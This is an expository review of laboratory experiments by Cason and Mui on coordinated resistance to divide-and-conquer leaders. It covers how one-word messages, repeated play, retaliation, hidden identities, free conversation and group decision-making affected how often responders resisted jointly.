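Victims announced resistance three-quarters of the time, but this had almost no effect unless the beneficiary also announced it. Beneficiaries did so about a third of the time. Joint resistance followed in 39 percent of those cases and in fewer than 1 percent of the others. A beneficiary who announced resistance but read that the victim intended to give in had good reason to keep her 9, and usually one or both of them backed down.

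These counts alone do not show whether the messages affected behavior, because responders chose their own messages and those who announced resistance might have resisted anyway. Cason and Mui partly address this by comparing each person's choices across periods with different messages. In their estimates, a victim's odds of challenging were about four times as high when only the beneficiary had announced resistance as when neither had, and about 55 times as high when both had. For beneficiaries, the odds were about six and 25 times as high. When only the victim had announced resistance, neither player's odds differed detectably from those after no announcement.

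The victim's reaction to the beneficiary's message is the more convincing evidence, because he did not write the message, while she may only have been announcing a decision she had already made. The best evidence that messages have an effect is still the comparison between sessions with and without them.

These estimates leave out anyone who always made the same choice in a given role, because the method needs choices that vary. This removed only 35 of the 890 decisions among victims, but 426 among beneficiaries, nearly half. Since beneficiaries challenged fairly rarely overall, most of those 426 decisions presumably came from people who never challenged in that role, whatever the victim wrote to them.

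### Why a free message can be believable

A beneficiary's promise of support isn't believable if all responders care only about money. Cason and Mui show that such messages can be believable when some responders are social types, who also want a transgressing leader to lose.

In the informative equilibrium, victims of both types and social beneficiaries announce resistance, while standard beneficiaries announce that they will acquiesce. The victim and a social beneficiary then challenge if both have announced resistance, and otherwise acquiesce. A standard beneficiary acquiesces regardless of the messages.

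No player can gain by being the only one to depart from this. The social beneficiary wants the leader defeated, and an honest message from her gets the victim to join in. The victim earns 7 from joint resistance and 2 from giving in, so he wants to encourage any beneficiary who might help. If she announces that she will acquiesce, he avoids the cost of a hopeless challenge. He has to send his message because she will not act without it, but she can't infer his type from it because both types of victim send it.

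The standard beneficiary has no reason to feign resistance. If she did, the victim would challenge alone and end up with 1, the leader would keep his 8, and she would still have 9. But lying costs her no money either, so even a slight wish to appear decent to the victim, whose money she is sharing, could make her lie. A slight dislike of lying, or of seeing the victim waste his money, would be enough to keep her honest.

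Honest messages solve two problems. A standard victim no longer has to guess whether his chance of support is above one in six. Even if only one beneficiary in twenty were a social type, she could identify herself and the two would resist. The social beneficiary no longer has to wonder whether the victim will leave her to challenge alone.

But messages do not turn standard types into social ones, so exploitation is still profitable unless more than 25 percent of beneficiaries are social types. This is the same threshold as in the good equilibrium without messages.

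The game always has an uninformative equilibrium too, which game theorists call babbling. Everyone ignores the messages because they carry no information, and nobody has a reason to make them informative because everyone ignores them. The responders then play as if they could not communicate.

The counts resemble the informative equilibrium much more than babbling, under which the outcome would not depend on what the beneficiary wrote. Joint resistance almost never occurred without her announcement, as the theory requires. Lone challenges, which the informative equilibrium rules out, also became less common, so messages spared some responders the cost of a futile challenge. Across all forms of matching, Cason and Mui found that a single responder challenged in 28 to 42 percent of transgressions without messages and still did so in 22 to 29 percent with them. The reduction under random matching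 is statistically significant.

### Why half of the mutual announcements failed

In the informative equilibrium, both responders resist whenever both announce resistance, but in the experiment at least one failed to resist in 118 of 228 such cases.

Messages work better in an ordinary stag hunt, where both players gain from coordinating. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) summarises earlier experiments in which players had trouble reaching the better outcome without communication but reached it regularly when everyone had to send a free message beforehand. A stag hunt player who expects the other to keep his word has a selfish reason to keep hers. In the resistance game, the beneficiary has such a reason only if she dislikes the leader's success enough to give up 2.

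The victims had little reason to back out. After a mutual announcement, beneficiaries must have challenged at least 48 percent of the time, because joint resistance occurred that often. A victim who challenged could expect at least 3.9, compared with 2 for giving in. If victims followed their own interest, most of the failures came from beneficiaries who announced resistance and then kept the money. This cannot be confirmed from the message counts, and some victims may have stopped trusting announcements after beneficiaries had failed to follow through earlier in the session.

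Some of these beneficiaries may have been standard types who sent a false message because it was free. Others may have meant it but lost their nerve. In the linear model of anger, a beneficiary who would pay 0.3 of a unit to take one unit from the leader should challenge only if she thinks the victim is at least 71 percent likely to do so. She prefers joint resistance to exploitation, but a few broken promises by victims could deter her. Under random matching, someone who broke her word also had little to fear from the person she had misled, since they would probably be in different groups in the next period.

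These failures to follow through kept exploitation profitable. Across all sessions, responders jointly resisted 124 of the 890 transgressions, or 14 percent. If every pair that announced resistance had carried it out, the rate would have been 27 percent, slightly above the level at which exploitation stops being profitable. This calculation assumes that people would have announced resistance just as often if they had been obliged to follow through, and they might have done so less often. Later experiments with free conversation test whether richer messages make people more likely to keep their word.

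### Messages that the leader can read

Cason and Mui found that responders wrote different messages when leaders could read them, and that leaders used the messages to decide whom to rob. Leaders can do this only if the messages reach them before they choose a victim, when neither responder knows who it will be.

Suppose that A says she will resist and B says she will acquiesce. Given the payoffs, a calculating leader who believes both messages should rob A and pay B, because a transgression succeeds whenever the beneficiary acquiesces, even if the victim resists. If he robbed B instead, the outcome would depend on A, who has said she will resist.

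This gives self-interested responders a reason to appear compliant. Suppose that a leader believes what he reads. He leaves both responders alone if both announce resistance, targets the resister if only one does, and picks a victim at random if neither does. If both announce resistance, each gets 8. If only one does, she gets 2 and the other gets 9. If neither does, each gets 5.5 on average. Each responder therefore earns more by announcing that she will acquiesce, whatever the other writes, because she gets 9 instead of 8 or 5.5 instead of 2. The choice of message is a prisoner's dilemma, since both responders follow this incentive and average 5.5, when they would each have earned 8 by announcing resistance.

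A visible message can also help the responders, because it is a threat to the leader as well as a promise to the other responder. A leader who reads two announcements of resistance may decide not to test them, whereas a private message can deter him only if he guesses what it says. Responders who understand this have a reason to announce resistance they do not intend, which gives leaders a reason to discount what they read. However, leaders did use the messages to choose their victims, which suggests that they did not dismiss them as bluff.

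Private messages therefore protect a responder who is willing to resist, because she can tell the other responder without identifying herself to the leader. Cason and Mui conclude that rulers and managers have an incentive to make their subordinates' communication observable. One of their examples from 2012 is China's then-new requirement that microblog users register under their real names. The other is a set of legal disputes in the United States and Britain over employees' use of company e-mail for union business and employers' monitoring of it.

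## Repeated play and retaliation by the leader

When a group stays together, a responder who breaks her word plays the next period with the person she misled. Promises should therefore be more credible than under random matching, and responders can learn from experience whom to rely on. But the leader also learns who opposes him and can use this to choose his next victim.

Cason and Mui varied how long groups stayed together in the 42 sessions that they reported in April 2012 and published in the *Economic Journal* in 2014. In the 50-period games, the same three people played together for the whole session. In the 8-period games, the experimenters regrouped everyone after every eighth period, which made six games per session. In the random-length games, an experimenter threw an eight-sided die after each period, and the groups broke up when it landed on 8. These sessions contained three to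 ten games. The expected length was eight periods, the same as in the 8-period games, because Cason and Mui followed the economist Pedro Dal Bó, who argued that comparing known and unknown endings requires holding the expected length constant.

For each game length, six sessions had no messages, and in another six the responders exchanged private one-word messages after the leader's choice, as under random matching. In the remaining six sessions, games lasted 8 periods and the leader could not tell which responder was which from one period to the next.

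### How much repetition achieved

These are average rates across sessions, leaving out the first twenty periods:

| Groups | Transgression, no messages | Transgression, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 50 periods | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| 8 periods | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
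| Random length | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

Repetition without messages reduced transgression slightly compared with random matching. The decrease was significant at the 5 percent level in the 50-period games, only at the 10 percent level in the 8-period games, and not significant in the random-length games. The tests were one-sided, checking only for a decrease, which makes significance easier to reach. Weingast's remedy for exploitation was repeated play without a known end. Leaders still transgressed nearly nine times out of ten in the random-length games, which come closest to that condition.

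Joint resistance was also somewhat more common in groups that stayed together, but a rank test on the published session figures shows no significant increase for any of the three lengths. At these rates of resistance, leaders earned between 6.9 and 7.3 on average from a divide-and-conquer transgression, compared with 6 from leaving both responders alone.

Knowing when the game would end seems to have made little difference. The transgression rate was higher in the random-length games than in either of the other two kinds of game, but not significantly. Cason and Mui take this as support for Benoit and Krishna's result that, in a game with several equilibria, peace can last even when players know which period is the last. This support is weak because a test with six sessions on each side would miss a moderate difference. The finding still contrasts with Dal Bó's work on the prisoner's dilemma,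 which found a marked difference in cooperation between games with known and unknown endings.

Adding messages lowered transgression at every length. The fall was significant at the 1 percent level in the random-length games, at 5 percent in the 50-period games and at 10 percent in the 8-period games. Joint resistance rose significantly in the 8-period and random-length games. It did not rise significantly in the 50-period games, where the average depends on one session with a rate of 88.9 percent. Without that session, the average would be 9.1 percent. The session is probably the one in which leaders transgressed only nine times after period twenty, which would mean that responders defeated them eight times.

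Messages alone deterred leaders about as well as repetition alone. Leaders transgressed 75.3 percent of the time with messages under random matching and 67.4 percent of the time in the 50-period games without messages, and the difference is not significant. Cason and Mui (2008) argued in an earlier working paper on these experiments, *Coordinating Collective Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, that messages coordinate resistance better than repetition does because they make it easier to find out who is willing to pay to punish a leader. The later figures support this only modestly. Joint resistance was 14.8 percent with messages alone and between 8.4 and 14.0 percent with repetition alone.

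Messages and repetition together reduced transgression by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the random-length games, repetition alone lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points and messages alone by about 17, but the two together lowered it by 39. The games with both were also the only ones in which average joint resistance exceeded the break-even rate of 25 percent. Leaders in these games earned about 5.8 from a divide-and-conquer transgression, slightly less than they would have earned by restraint, but they still transgressed more than half of the time. One reason is that resistance was below 20 percent in three sessions, so transgression was profitable there. Another is that a leader who has just met two strangers may accept a loss to find out whether they will resist.

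### Why resistance fades within a game

The overall rates of joint resistance understate how often responders resist at first. In the 8-period games without messages, they jointly resisted 22.5 percent of transgressions in the first period of a game, compared with 8.4 percent across periods after the twentieth. In the 50-period games, the first-period rate was 25.0 percent.

Part of the decline is a selection effect. Leaders who meet determined resistance stop transgressing, while those who meet none continue to transgress in every period. The transgressions that occur late in a game therefore come mostly from groups that have given up resisting.

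A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that in 30 of 100 groups the responders jointly resist every transgression, and in the other 70 they never do. Every leader transgresses in the first two periods of an 8-period game, and the leaders who met joint resistance both times then stop. Joint resistance is 30 percent in each of the first two periods and zero in the remaining six. Over the whole game, responders jointly resist 60 of 620 transgressions, or 9.7 percent, even though almost a third of the groups have stopped their leader from transgressing. The transgression rate is 77.5 percent. Both rates are close to those Cason and Mui observed in the 8-period games without messages (8.4 and 79.8 percent), although many other patterns of behaviour would fit as well.

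The transgression rate is the better measure of the effect of repetition because it also counts the periods in which leaders did not transgress. By that measure, most groups in the 8-period games were still exploited most of the time.

To test for the decline, Cason and Mui compared the first three periods of each game with the later ones, leaving out the first sixteen periods of each session, when subjects were still learning the rules. With messages, joint resistance fell from 33.0 to 16.3 percent in the random-length games and from 26.4 to 11.3 percent in the 8-period games. Under random matching with messages, the rate over the same part of the session was 12.6 percent. Groups that stayed together therefore resisted significantly more than randomly matched groups at the start of a game and about as much later. Without messages, the early rate was higher than the later rate in five of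 the six sessions with 8-period games.

This pattern does not fit Weingast's trigger strategies, under which the leader never transgresses and responders have nothing to resist. But the pattern doesn't show why resistance fails. Any mixture of willing and unwilling pairs would produce a decline, and so would people who try resisting once with each new group and then give up.

### How the leader can punish a beneficiary who resists

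Cason and Mui describe how the leader can use the history of the game against the responders.

Suppose the leader takes from A in the first period and offers B a share. B dislikes this and challenges. A challenges too, and the leader ends the period with nothing. He now knows that B will stand up for A, so taking from A again would probably fail. He does not yet know whether A would stand up for B, so in the second period he takes from B and offers A the share.

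A now gets 9 if he lets the leader exploit B and 7 if he helps B, who has just helped him. If he cares only about money, he takes the 9. B has then given up 2 to rescue A and become the victim in his place, possibly for the rest of the game.

B can foresee this before she makes her first choice. Whether resisting is wise depends on how A will behave once he is the beneficiary, and she has no evidence about that. She learns little from seeing him challenge as a victim, since a selfish victim would also challenge if he thought she would join him. She may therefore take the leader's money even though she wants the leader to lose and would have resisted in a single encounter.

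Once B has challenged, switching victims may be the leader's most profitable option, so he need not be vindictive to do it. He would be unwise to commit to robbing A whatever happens, because A and a sympathetic B could then defeat him in every period.

### The signalling equilibrium

Cason and Mui formalize this reasoning as an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The responders are again standard or social types. Players cannot see each other's types, but a player can reveal their type through a signal, an action that lowers their own payoff.

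In the first period, the leader picks a victim at random, say A. A challenges whatever his type, because B might join him. B challenges if she is a social type and acquiesces if she is a standard type, so the other two players learn her type from her choice.

The second period depends on how the other responder reacted when the leader took from A in the first. If she acquiesced, the leader keeps taking from A, and both responders acquiesce from then on. If she challenged, the leader takes from her instead and offers A the share. She challenges again, this time as the victim, and A reveals his type by challenging if he is a social type and acquiescing if he is not.

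From the third period on, the players have nothing left to learn. If A acquiesced, the leader takes from B in every remaining period and neither responder resists. If A challenged, the leader has learned that each responder will defend the other, so he takes nothing for the rest of the game.

Even in groups where resistance succeeds, the leader transgresses twice and loses both times before he stops. This is because the responders in the signalling equilibrium have to show, one after the other, that they will resist, and the first to do so takes the greater risk. In Weingast's model, the responders deter the leader from the start because everyone already knows that both will resist.

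The table shows how large that risk is under the standard payoffs, giving B's earnings over a game of exactly eight periods. The last row assumes an anger coefficient a of 1/2, so it subtracts half a unit for every unit that a transgressing leader earns.

| Period | B takes the money | B resists, A is a social type | B resists, A is a standard type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
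| 3 to 8, each | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Total earnings | 72 | 62 | 20 |
| Total value to B if a = 1/2 | 40 | 62 | −8 |

A purely selfish B never resists, because she earns 10 less than by taking the money even if everything goes well. An angry B gains 22 if A turns out to be a social type and loses 48 if he does not. If s is the probability that he is a social type, she prefers to resist when

62s − 8(1 − s) > 40, that is, when s is above about 0.69.

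In a single encounter with a victim who was certain to challenge, the same B would resist, since joint resistance is worth 7 to her and acquiescing 5. Because she could now become the next victim, she needs to be more than two-thirds sure she can rely on A. At ten US cents a franc, the rate in the Purdue instructions for the random-length games with messages, she would risk a fall in earnings from $7.20 to $2.00.

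The leader's willingness to switch victims also depends on s. After losing in the first period, he can earn 42 over the remaining seven periods if he stops taking. If he takes from B instead, he earns 56 if A is a standard type. If A is a social type, he loses once more before stopping and earns 36. Switching is therefore at least as good as stopping when s is 0.7 or lower. Social beneficiaries resist and leaders switch in only a narrow range of s when a is 1/2, but in a much wider range, from about 0.45 to 0.7, when a is 1.

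The model is useful for identifying the obstacle to joint resistance, but by this arithmetic its equilibrium poorly fits the amount of resistance in the laboratory. It implies that the rate of joint resistance in the first period should equal the share of social types, and that rate was 22.5 percent in the 8-period games without messages. If only 22.5 percent of responders were social types, a social beneficiary would resist only if she were willing to give up about two units of her own money to take one from the leader. Few people are likely to be angry enough to do that. More probably, some beneficiaries did not foresee the leader's retaliation, did not expect it to last, or were too optimistic about the other responder.

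### What leaders did after a beneficiary resisted

Leaders tended to victimize beneficiaries who had challenged them. Cason and Mui looked at 8-period games in which the leader transgressed in at least six periods. In nine of these games, the leader started with divide-and-conquer and only the beneficiary challenged. The leader then switched to victimizing the beneficiary in eight of the nine. In another 13 games, both responders challenged in the first period, and the leader switched to victimizing the beneficiary in ten.

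These counts exclude most of the leaders who stopped in response to resistance, because a leader who stops early will not have transgressed in six of the eight periods. The counts therefore show whom leaders targeted when they kept exploiting, but provide little evidence of how likely a beneficiary was to suffer for resisting.

The leader's other common reaction was to stop. Cason and Mui also counted 30 games in which the leader had tried divide-and-conquer but then took nothing in at least half of the periods, including the last. The beneficiary resisted at some point in 26 of them. A beneficiary who wanted the exploitation to stop thus had little hope of that without resisting, but at least 22 games in which she resisted at the outset still became mostly exploitation. Resistance looks like a gamble, although the two sets of counts use different definitions of it and so do not give its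 exact odds.

A statistical analysis of more than a thousand leader decisions across all the repeated games shows the same pattern. After a beneficiary had challenged, the leader's odds of switching to the other responder rather than staying with the same victim were about 2.3 times as high as when she had not. His odds of giving up transgression were about 2.2 times as high. A challenge by the victim had no detectable effect on either. Leaders seem to have understood that a victim's challenge could not hurt them unless the beneficiary challenged too.

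### Hiding the beneficiary's identity

If fear of retaliation keeps beneficiaries from resisting, they should resist more when the leader cannot retaliate. Cason and Mui tested this in six further sessions of 8-period games without messages. The same three people stayed together, but the computer randomly reassigned the labels "Person 2" and "Person 3" each period. The leader could still rob one responder and pay the other, but he could not tell whether the person he was robbing had been the victim or the beneficiary in the previous period. The responders lost much less information, because each knew that the other responder was always the same person.

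After the first twenty periods, beneficiaries challenged 30.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.8 percent when their labels stayed fixed. Joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. The first difference is significant at the 1 percent level and the second at the 5 percent level, both in one-sided tests. Victims also seem to have supported resisting beneficiaries more often, joining them in roughly four-fifths of cases instead of two-thirds.

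This change raised joint resistance to 24.8 percent, compared with 16.0 percent with messages in the same 8-period games. At 24.8 percent, resistance is almost exactly at the break-even level, where a divide-and-conquer transgression earns the leader 6.02 on average, against 6 for restraint.

The experiment is the most direct evidence that the leader's ability to single out a resister matters, but shuffling the labels also changed beneficiaries' incentives. When labels are fixed, a beneficiary who stays quiet can hope to earn 9 in every period. When they change at random, the leader cannot take from the same person each time, and a responder who lets exploitation continue averages 5.5 a period, as under random matching. Even a selfish beneficiary could then gain by resisting if it led to one later period in which the leader took nothing. Some of the increase may therefore come from beneficiaries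 who could no longer count on earning 9, rather than from social types who no longer feared retaliation. Cason and Mui attribute the increase to the removal of the threat, but the design does not separate the two explanations.

Joint resistance also declined within these games in all six sessions, even though leaders could not target anyone, so the decline described above does not depend on retaliation. Retaliation has more effect on how many beneficiaries resist at all.

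### Messages in lasting groups

Private messages do not protect a beneficiary in the same way. The leader cannot read them, but he sees her challenge and can still make her his next victim. Messages do let her check first that the victim intends to challenge, so she can avoid risking retaliation for a challenge the victim does not join.

The informative equilibrium of the one-shot game also exists in the repeated game. If B resists and the leader then retaliates against her, she learns from A's next message whether he will help. If A announces that he will acquiesce, she can avoid the cost of a hopeless challenge and end that period with 2 instead of 1. Cason and Mui argue that this makes her more willing to resist in the first place.

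With the standard payoffs, the effect is tiny. In the 8-period example with a = 1/2, saving 1 unit in the second period lowers the required probability that A is a social type from about 68.6 to 68.1 percent. B still can't find out A's type in advance, because A announces resistance as a victim whatever his type. If messages made a large difference, they must have done so mainly by reassuring beneficiaries that the victim would challenge in the current period. Beneficiaries had reason to doubt this in the laboratory, where victims often did not challenge, though in the signalling equilibrium they always do at first.

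The results suggest that such reassurance mattered. These are the rates of joint resistance after each combination of messages, with the random-matching results for comparison:

| Who announced resistance | Random matching | 50 periods | 8 periods | Random length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1.1% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Only the beneficiary | 11.5% | 33.3% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
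| Both | 48.2% | 63.6% | 69.6% | 65.0% |

As in single encounters, joint resistance was rare unless the beneficiary announced that she would resist. But when both responders announced resistance, they were more likely to follow through in lasting groups. Across the three lengths, they did so in 227 of 343 cases (66 percent), compared with 48 percent under random matching. This is probably partly because someone who breaks a promise to a partner she will meet again has more to lose.

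Repetition did not make beneficiaries announce resistance more often. They did so after 27 to 34 percent of transgressions in lasting groups and 34 percent under random matching. Selection affects these figures too, because leaders tended to stop transgressing when their group had a beneficiary willing to resist, so those beneficiaries had fewer occasions to announce it.

The first period of a game avoids that problem, because no leader has yet had a chance to react to the responders in his group. In the 50-period games, joint resistance in the first period rose from 25.0 percent without messages to 80.6 percent with them, a difference significant at the 5 percent level. In the 8-period games, it rose from 22.5 to 32.8 percent, just short of significance at that level. The 80.6 percent figure comes from the opening decisions of only 18 groups, made in people's first few minutes with the game.

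Cason and Mui argue from these results that rulers who divide and conquer have reason to suppress clubs, cafés and religious meetings even if nobody discusses politics there, because people who deal with each other regularly learn who has a sense of fairness. The experiments support only part of this argument. Regular contact without messages reduced exploitation modestly, and had no detectable effect in the random-length games. The reduction was much larger when people could also tell each other what they intended to do.

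Past conduct helped responders predict each other when they had no other information. In the 8-period games without messages, if both responders had challenged the previous transgression, the victim's odds of challenging the next one were about 14 times as high as if neither had, and the beneficiary's were about 31 times as high. In the random-length games, a history of joint resistance raised the victim's odds of challenging but had no detectable effect on the beneficiary's.

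Once responders could send messages, their past conduct added little to predictions of their choices. Cason and Mui estimated the effects of past resistance and current messages together, then tested how much worse the model fitted when they left out either one. On their scale, a loss of fit above about 7.8 is significant at the 5 percent level. For beneficiaries' choices in the random-length games, leaving out past resistance worsened the fit by 1.4, and leaving out messages worsened it by 81.6. The corresponding losses were 2.0 and 43.0 in the 8-period games, and 9.2 and 52.4 in the 50-period games. Past resistance helped more in predicting victims' choices, but leaving out messages still worsened the fit at least five times as much at every game length.

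As in single encounters, the victim's reaction to the beneficiary's message is the better evidence that messages changed behaviour. When only the beneficiary had announced resistance, a victim's odds of challenging were about 5 to 18 times as high as when neither player had, controlling for what happened in the previous transgression.

Messages have an advantage over past conduct because the leader keeps changing the responders' situation. A responder who challenged in the last period may have done so as a victim, with much to gain, and may now be the beneficiary. Even a responder who once resisted as a beneficiary may have given up since, particularly if the leader punished her for it. A message refers to the decision that both responders are about to make in their current roles.

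## Free conversation, between individuals and between groups

A responder who can send only X or Y can announce what she intends to do, but she can't explain why, ask for help or answer an objection. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, tested the effect of letting responders talk freely. The leader again decided whether to take from a victim and share the proceeds with a beneficiary. In some treatments the responders could exchange only restricted messages. In the Rich Communication treatment, they could write back and forth and say whatever they liked. Responders jointly resisted 15 percent of the time with restricted messages and 58 percent of the time with free conversation.

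The 15 percent rate is almost the same as the 14.8 percent for one-word messages in single encounters, which left exploitation profitable. At 58 percent, exploitation is clearly unprofitable. With the standard payoffs, a divide-and-conquer transgression succeeds 42 percent of the time and earns the leader an average of 8 × 0.42, or about 3.4, compared with 6 for leaving both responders alone. Among the one-word treatments, the random-length games lowered the leader's average the most, but only to about 5.8.

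A victim still loses if the leader tries to take from him. If resistance succeeds 58 percent of the time, he averages at most about 4.9 (7 when it succeeds and 2 when both give in), compared with 8 if the leader takes nothing. Conversation therefore protects him fully only if the leader expects it to work and doesn't try.

The leader might also respond by paying the beneficiary more, which the standard game does not allow, but he could not raise the payment by much. A successful transgression gives him 9 before he shares anything. If he passed on 2 instead of 1, he would keep 7, and exploitation would earn him less on average than restraint once responders resisted more than one time in seven. If he passed on 3, he would keep 6, no more than he gets by restraint. But even a payment of 2 would make the beneficiary harder to recruit into resisting. Resisting would cost her 3 and the leader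 7, so a beneficiary moved only by anger would need a coefficient a above 3/7, compared with 1/4 under the usual payment.

### Free wording or repeated chances

Unlike a single fixed message, free conversation lets responders choose their own words and go back and forth several times, stating their intentions, answering each other and revising their plans.

Theory gives some reason to think that repeated chances to communicate would be enough for players to coordinate. *Intention or Request* (Wang and Flannery, 2021) describes a model by the economist Matthew Rabin in which players simultaneously state their plans, for as many rounds as they like, before playing a coordination game. They end up at an equilibrium where no other equilibrium is better for everyone. For a beneficiary who wants the leader to lose, the resistance game is a coordination game of this kind, so a few rounds of X and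 Y might let her and the victim coordinate on resisting.

Researchers can separate the effect of free wording from that of repeated chances to communicate by comparing conversation with fixed messages that responders may send more than once. If the repeated chances accounted for most of the effect of conversation, repeated fixed messages should raise resistance nearly as much. Cason and Mui conclude that the effect came more from the free wording than from the "multiple and iterative opportunities to indicate intentions". The repeated chances may still have contributed.

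The message counts from the earlier single encounters make this conclusion plausible. In those 890 transgressions, the victim usually announced resistance, and the missing announcement was the beneficiary's. There were only 78 cases in which the beneficiary announced resistance and the victim did not. If a second round of messages had turned all 78 into mutual announcements, and responders had then followed through as often as other pairs did, joint resistance would have risen from 14 to about 17 percent. A second round might also have brought in some beneficiaries who had expected the victim to give in, but they could already have announced resistance at no cost in the first round.

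Better follow-through on announcements could not by itself have produced a joint resistance rate of 58 percent. Beneficiaries announced resistance in 34 percent of those transgressions, so the rate would have been only about 34 percent even if every such announcement had led to joint resistance. To reach 58 percent, more than a third of the beneficiaries who announced that they would acquiesce would have had to resist instead. The exact fraction means little because the comparison is between different experiments with different subjects. Still, free conversation seems to have persuaded people to resist who would not even have said they would when their only choice was between X and Y.

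This is hard to reconcile with the model with fixed types, in which a beneficiary either wants the leader to lose or doesn't, and messages only help the willing ones to coordinate. If that model is right, well over half of the responders must have been social types, and most of them must have failed to say so when they could have done it for free. It seems more likely that conversation changes what a beneficiary wants to do.

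### How conversation could win over a beneficiary

One possibility is that she makes a promise and then dislikes breaking it. Let k be the amount of money she would give up to avoid breaking her word. With a for her anger at the leader and s for her sympathy with the victim, as before, and a victim who is certain to challenge, she resists when

8a + 6s + k > 2.

Someone with a and s both equal to 0.1 would not resist on those motives alone, because the two motives together contribute only 1.4. Once she has promised, a k just above 0.6 is enough to make her resist, which is probably about six American cents at the stakes in the earlier experiments. So if many beneficiaries are already near the threshold, conversation could change behaviour a lot without making anybody much angrier or kinder.

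About half of the mutual announcements in single encounters failed, even though a one-word announcement is also a kind of promise. Wording may affect how strongly people feel bound. Wang and Flannery tested a small change in wording with 130 students, who each played three two-player games, each with a different partner. In one treatment, the sender could say "I plan to choose" and name one of two shapes. In another, the sender could say "I want you to choose" and name a shape. A third group sent no messages.

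Allowing subjects to phrase suggestions as requests mattered in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but hardly mattered in a stag hunt or in a game with two equilibria, each favouring a different player. In the prisoner's dilemma, more subjects suggested cooperation when they could phrase it as a request, and they more often did something other than what they had suggested. Wang and Flannery think that aversion to lying explains this, since someone who asks her partner to cooperate and then defects has not strictly lied.

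In the resistance game, a victim who announces that he will challenge has a selfish reason to do it if the beneficiary believes him and joins in. Game theorists call such a message self-committing. A self-interested beneficiary's announcement is not self-committing, because she earns more by going back on it. Her position is like that of a player in the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which Wang and Flannery found that phrasing matters.

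Free wording could also hurt the victim. A beneficiary who must send X or Y has to say something definite, while in conversation she can express sympathy, avoid committing herself and keep the money without having lied. The victim can respond by asking her directly what she will do, which a menu of statements of intent would not allow. Wang and Flannery cite a trust experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, in which communication had a stronger effect when messages were less restricted than a ready-made promise.

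Conversation also lets people show how much they care. Wang and Houser (2019), in *Demanding or deferring*, found that free-form messages convey both the sender's intentions and his attitude, meaning how strongly he wants the other player to follow the message. People responded to both, and attitude significantly improved coordination. A victim who sends X looks the same whether he is resigned or desperate for help, but in his own words he can show which he is. However, Wang and Houser studied coordination, where a player who gives way can still benefit. A beneficiary who gives way to an insistent victim loses 2, so insistence alone might work less well on her.

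Finally, responders who write freely can make conditional plans. The economists David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn studied a collusion game in which some subjects could send only limited messages, which didn't let them tell each other how they would respond to different actions. These messages increased collusion at first, but the increase soon disappeared. In the resistance game, a conditional plan would help most where groups stay together and the leader can retaliate. A beneficiary who fears retaliation can't say so with an X, but in conversation she can ask the victim to promise to support her if the leader switches victims, and can make her help depend on his answer. His promise is still cheap talk, but he would have to break it openly with somebody he will meet again.

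### What victims and beneficiaries wrote

Cason and Mui analysed the responders' messages as well as their actions. As one would expect from the payoffs, victims started writing sooner and wrote more vigorously, while beneficiaries more often proposed to acquiesce.

Surprisingly, conversation worked so well even though one side often began by arguing for surrender. Conversation also lets responders who are content with the leader's payment try to talk the victim out of resisting. A self-interested victim has good reason to agree if he is convinced that the other responder won't help him resist, so even an unwelcome proposal to acquiesce can be useful to him.

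With simultaneous one-word messages, a beneficiary who leans towards acquiescing says so and the exchange ends. In conversation the victim can reply. This may be why the effects of wording and of repeated chances to speak are hard to separate completely. The victim needs another turn to answer the beneficiary, but if he can only send X again, he tells her nothing new. The 58 percent figure suggests that victims often found something better to say, but it doesn't show which arguments worked. The victims who argued more vigorously may simply have been those who already had a promising partner. To find out which arguments work, experimenters would have to assign them, for example by letting some victims appeal only to fairness and others only to self-interest.

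### Groups in place of individuals

In many of the cases that motivated these experiments, the parties were groups, such as unions, companies or governments, whose members may talk each other into more generous or more selfish choices. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, compared individuals and groups in repeated games. One person held each role in the individual game, as in the earlier experiments, while in the group game the leader and both responders were each a group.

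Earlier research gave good reason to expect that groups would be more selfish than individuals and that exploitation would be worse. Psychologists have long reported that groups tend to compete more than individuals do in the same situation, and Charness and the economist Matthias Sutter titled their 2012 review of the economic experiments *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*. A beneficiary group that reasons more carefully about money should notice that it earns more by acquiescing, and a leader group should notice this too and take advantage of it.

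Groups and individuals did not differ measurably in how often leaders used divide-and-conquer or how often responders resisted it. Communication helped deter leaders in the group game, as it had among individuals.

Groups need not behave like individuals, even when they are made up of the same sort of people, so the similarity is less straightforward than it looks. Suppose that 20 percent of people would resist as beneficiaries, and that people are assigned to groups of three at random. If each group always followed its initial majority, only about 10 percent of groups would resist. If a single determined member could always persuade the other two, about 49 percent would. For the group rate to be close to 20 percent, willing members would have to persuade the others sometimes and give in at other times. Alternatively, being in a group may have made people more selfish and also better at seeing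 the long-run value of deterring the leader, with the two effects cancelling out.

Groups may also have had little room to do worse than individuals, who jointly resisted only 8 to 14 percent of the time in the earlier repeated games without messages. If groups resisted half as often, the rate would drop by only 4 to 7 percentage points, which is hard to detect in data that vary as much as those did. Groups also yield less data per person, since nine people produce three leaders' decisions per period when they play as individuals but only one when they play in groups of three. The experiment makes it unlikely that group decisions greatly increase exploitation in this game, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

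Communication helped to deter leaders even when the players were groups, although a promise between two groups is less personal than one between two people, and a member who wants to break it can share the blame with others. In this game, however, the leader had to deal with each group as a unit. A government facing two unions might offer something to a few officials within one of them, and the experiment did not test how well a group would hold together in that case.

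### What conversations can reveal about fairness

Victims and beneficiaries wrote different things, in line with their earnings, but these differences do not explain why some beneficiaries resisted. Free conversation could help explain this, because people writing in their own words may give their reasons. Group members who decide together also have to persuade each other, so their discussions could reveal motives that an individual would keep private.

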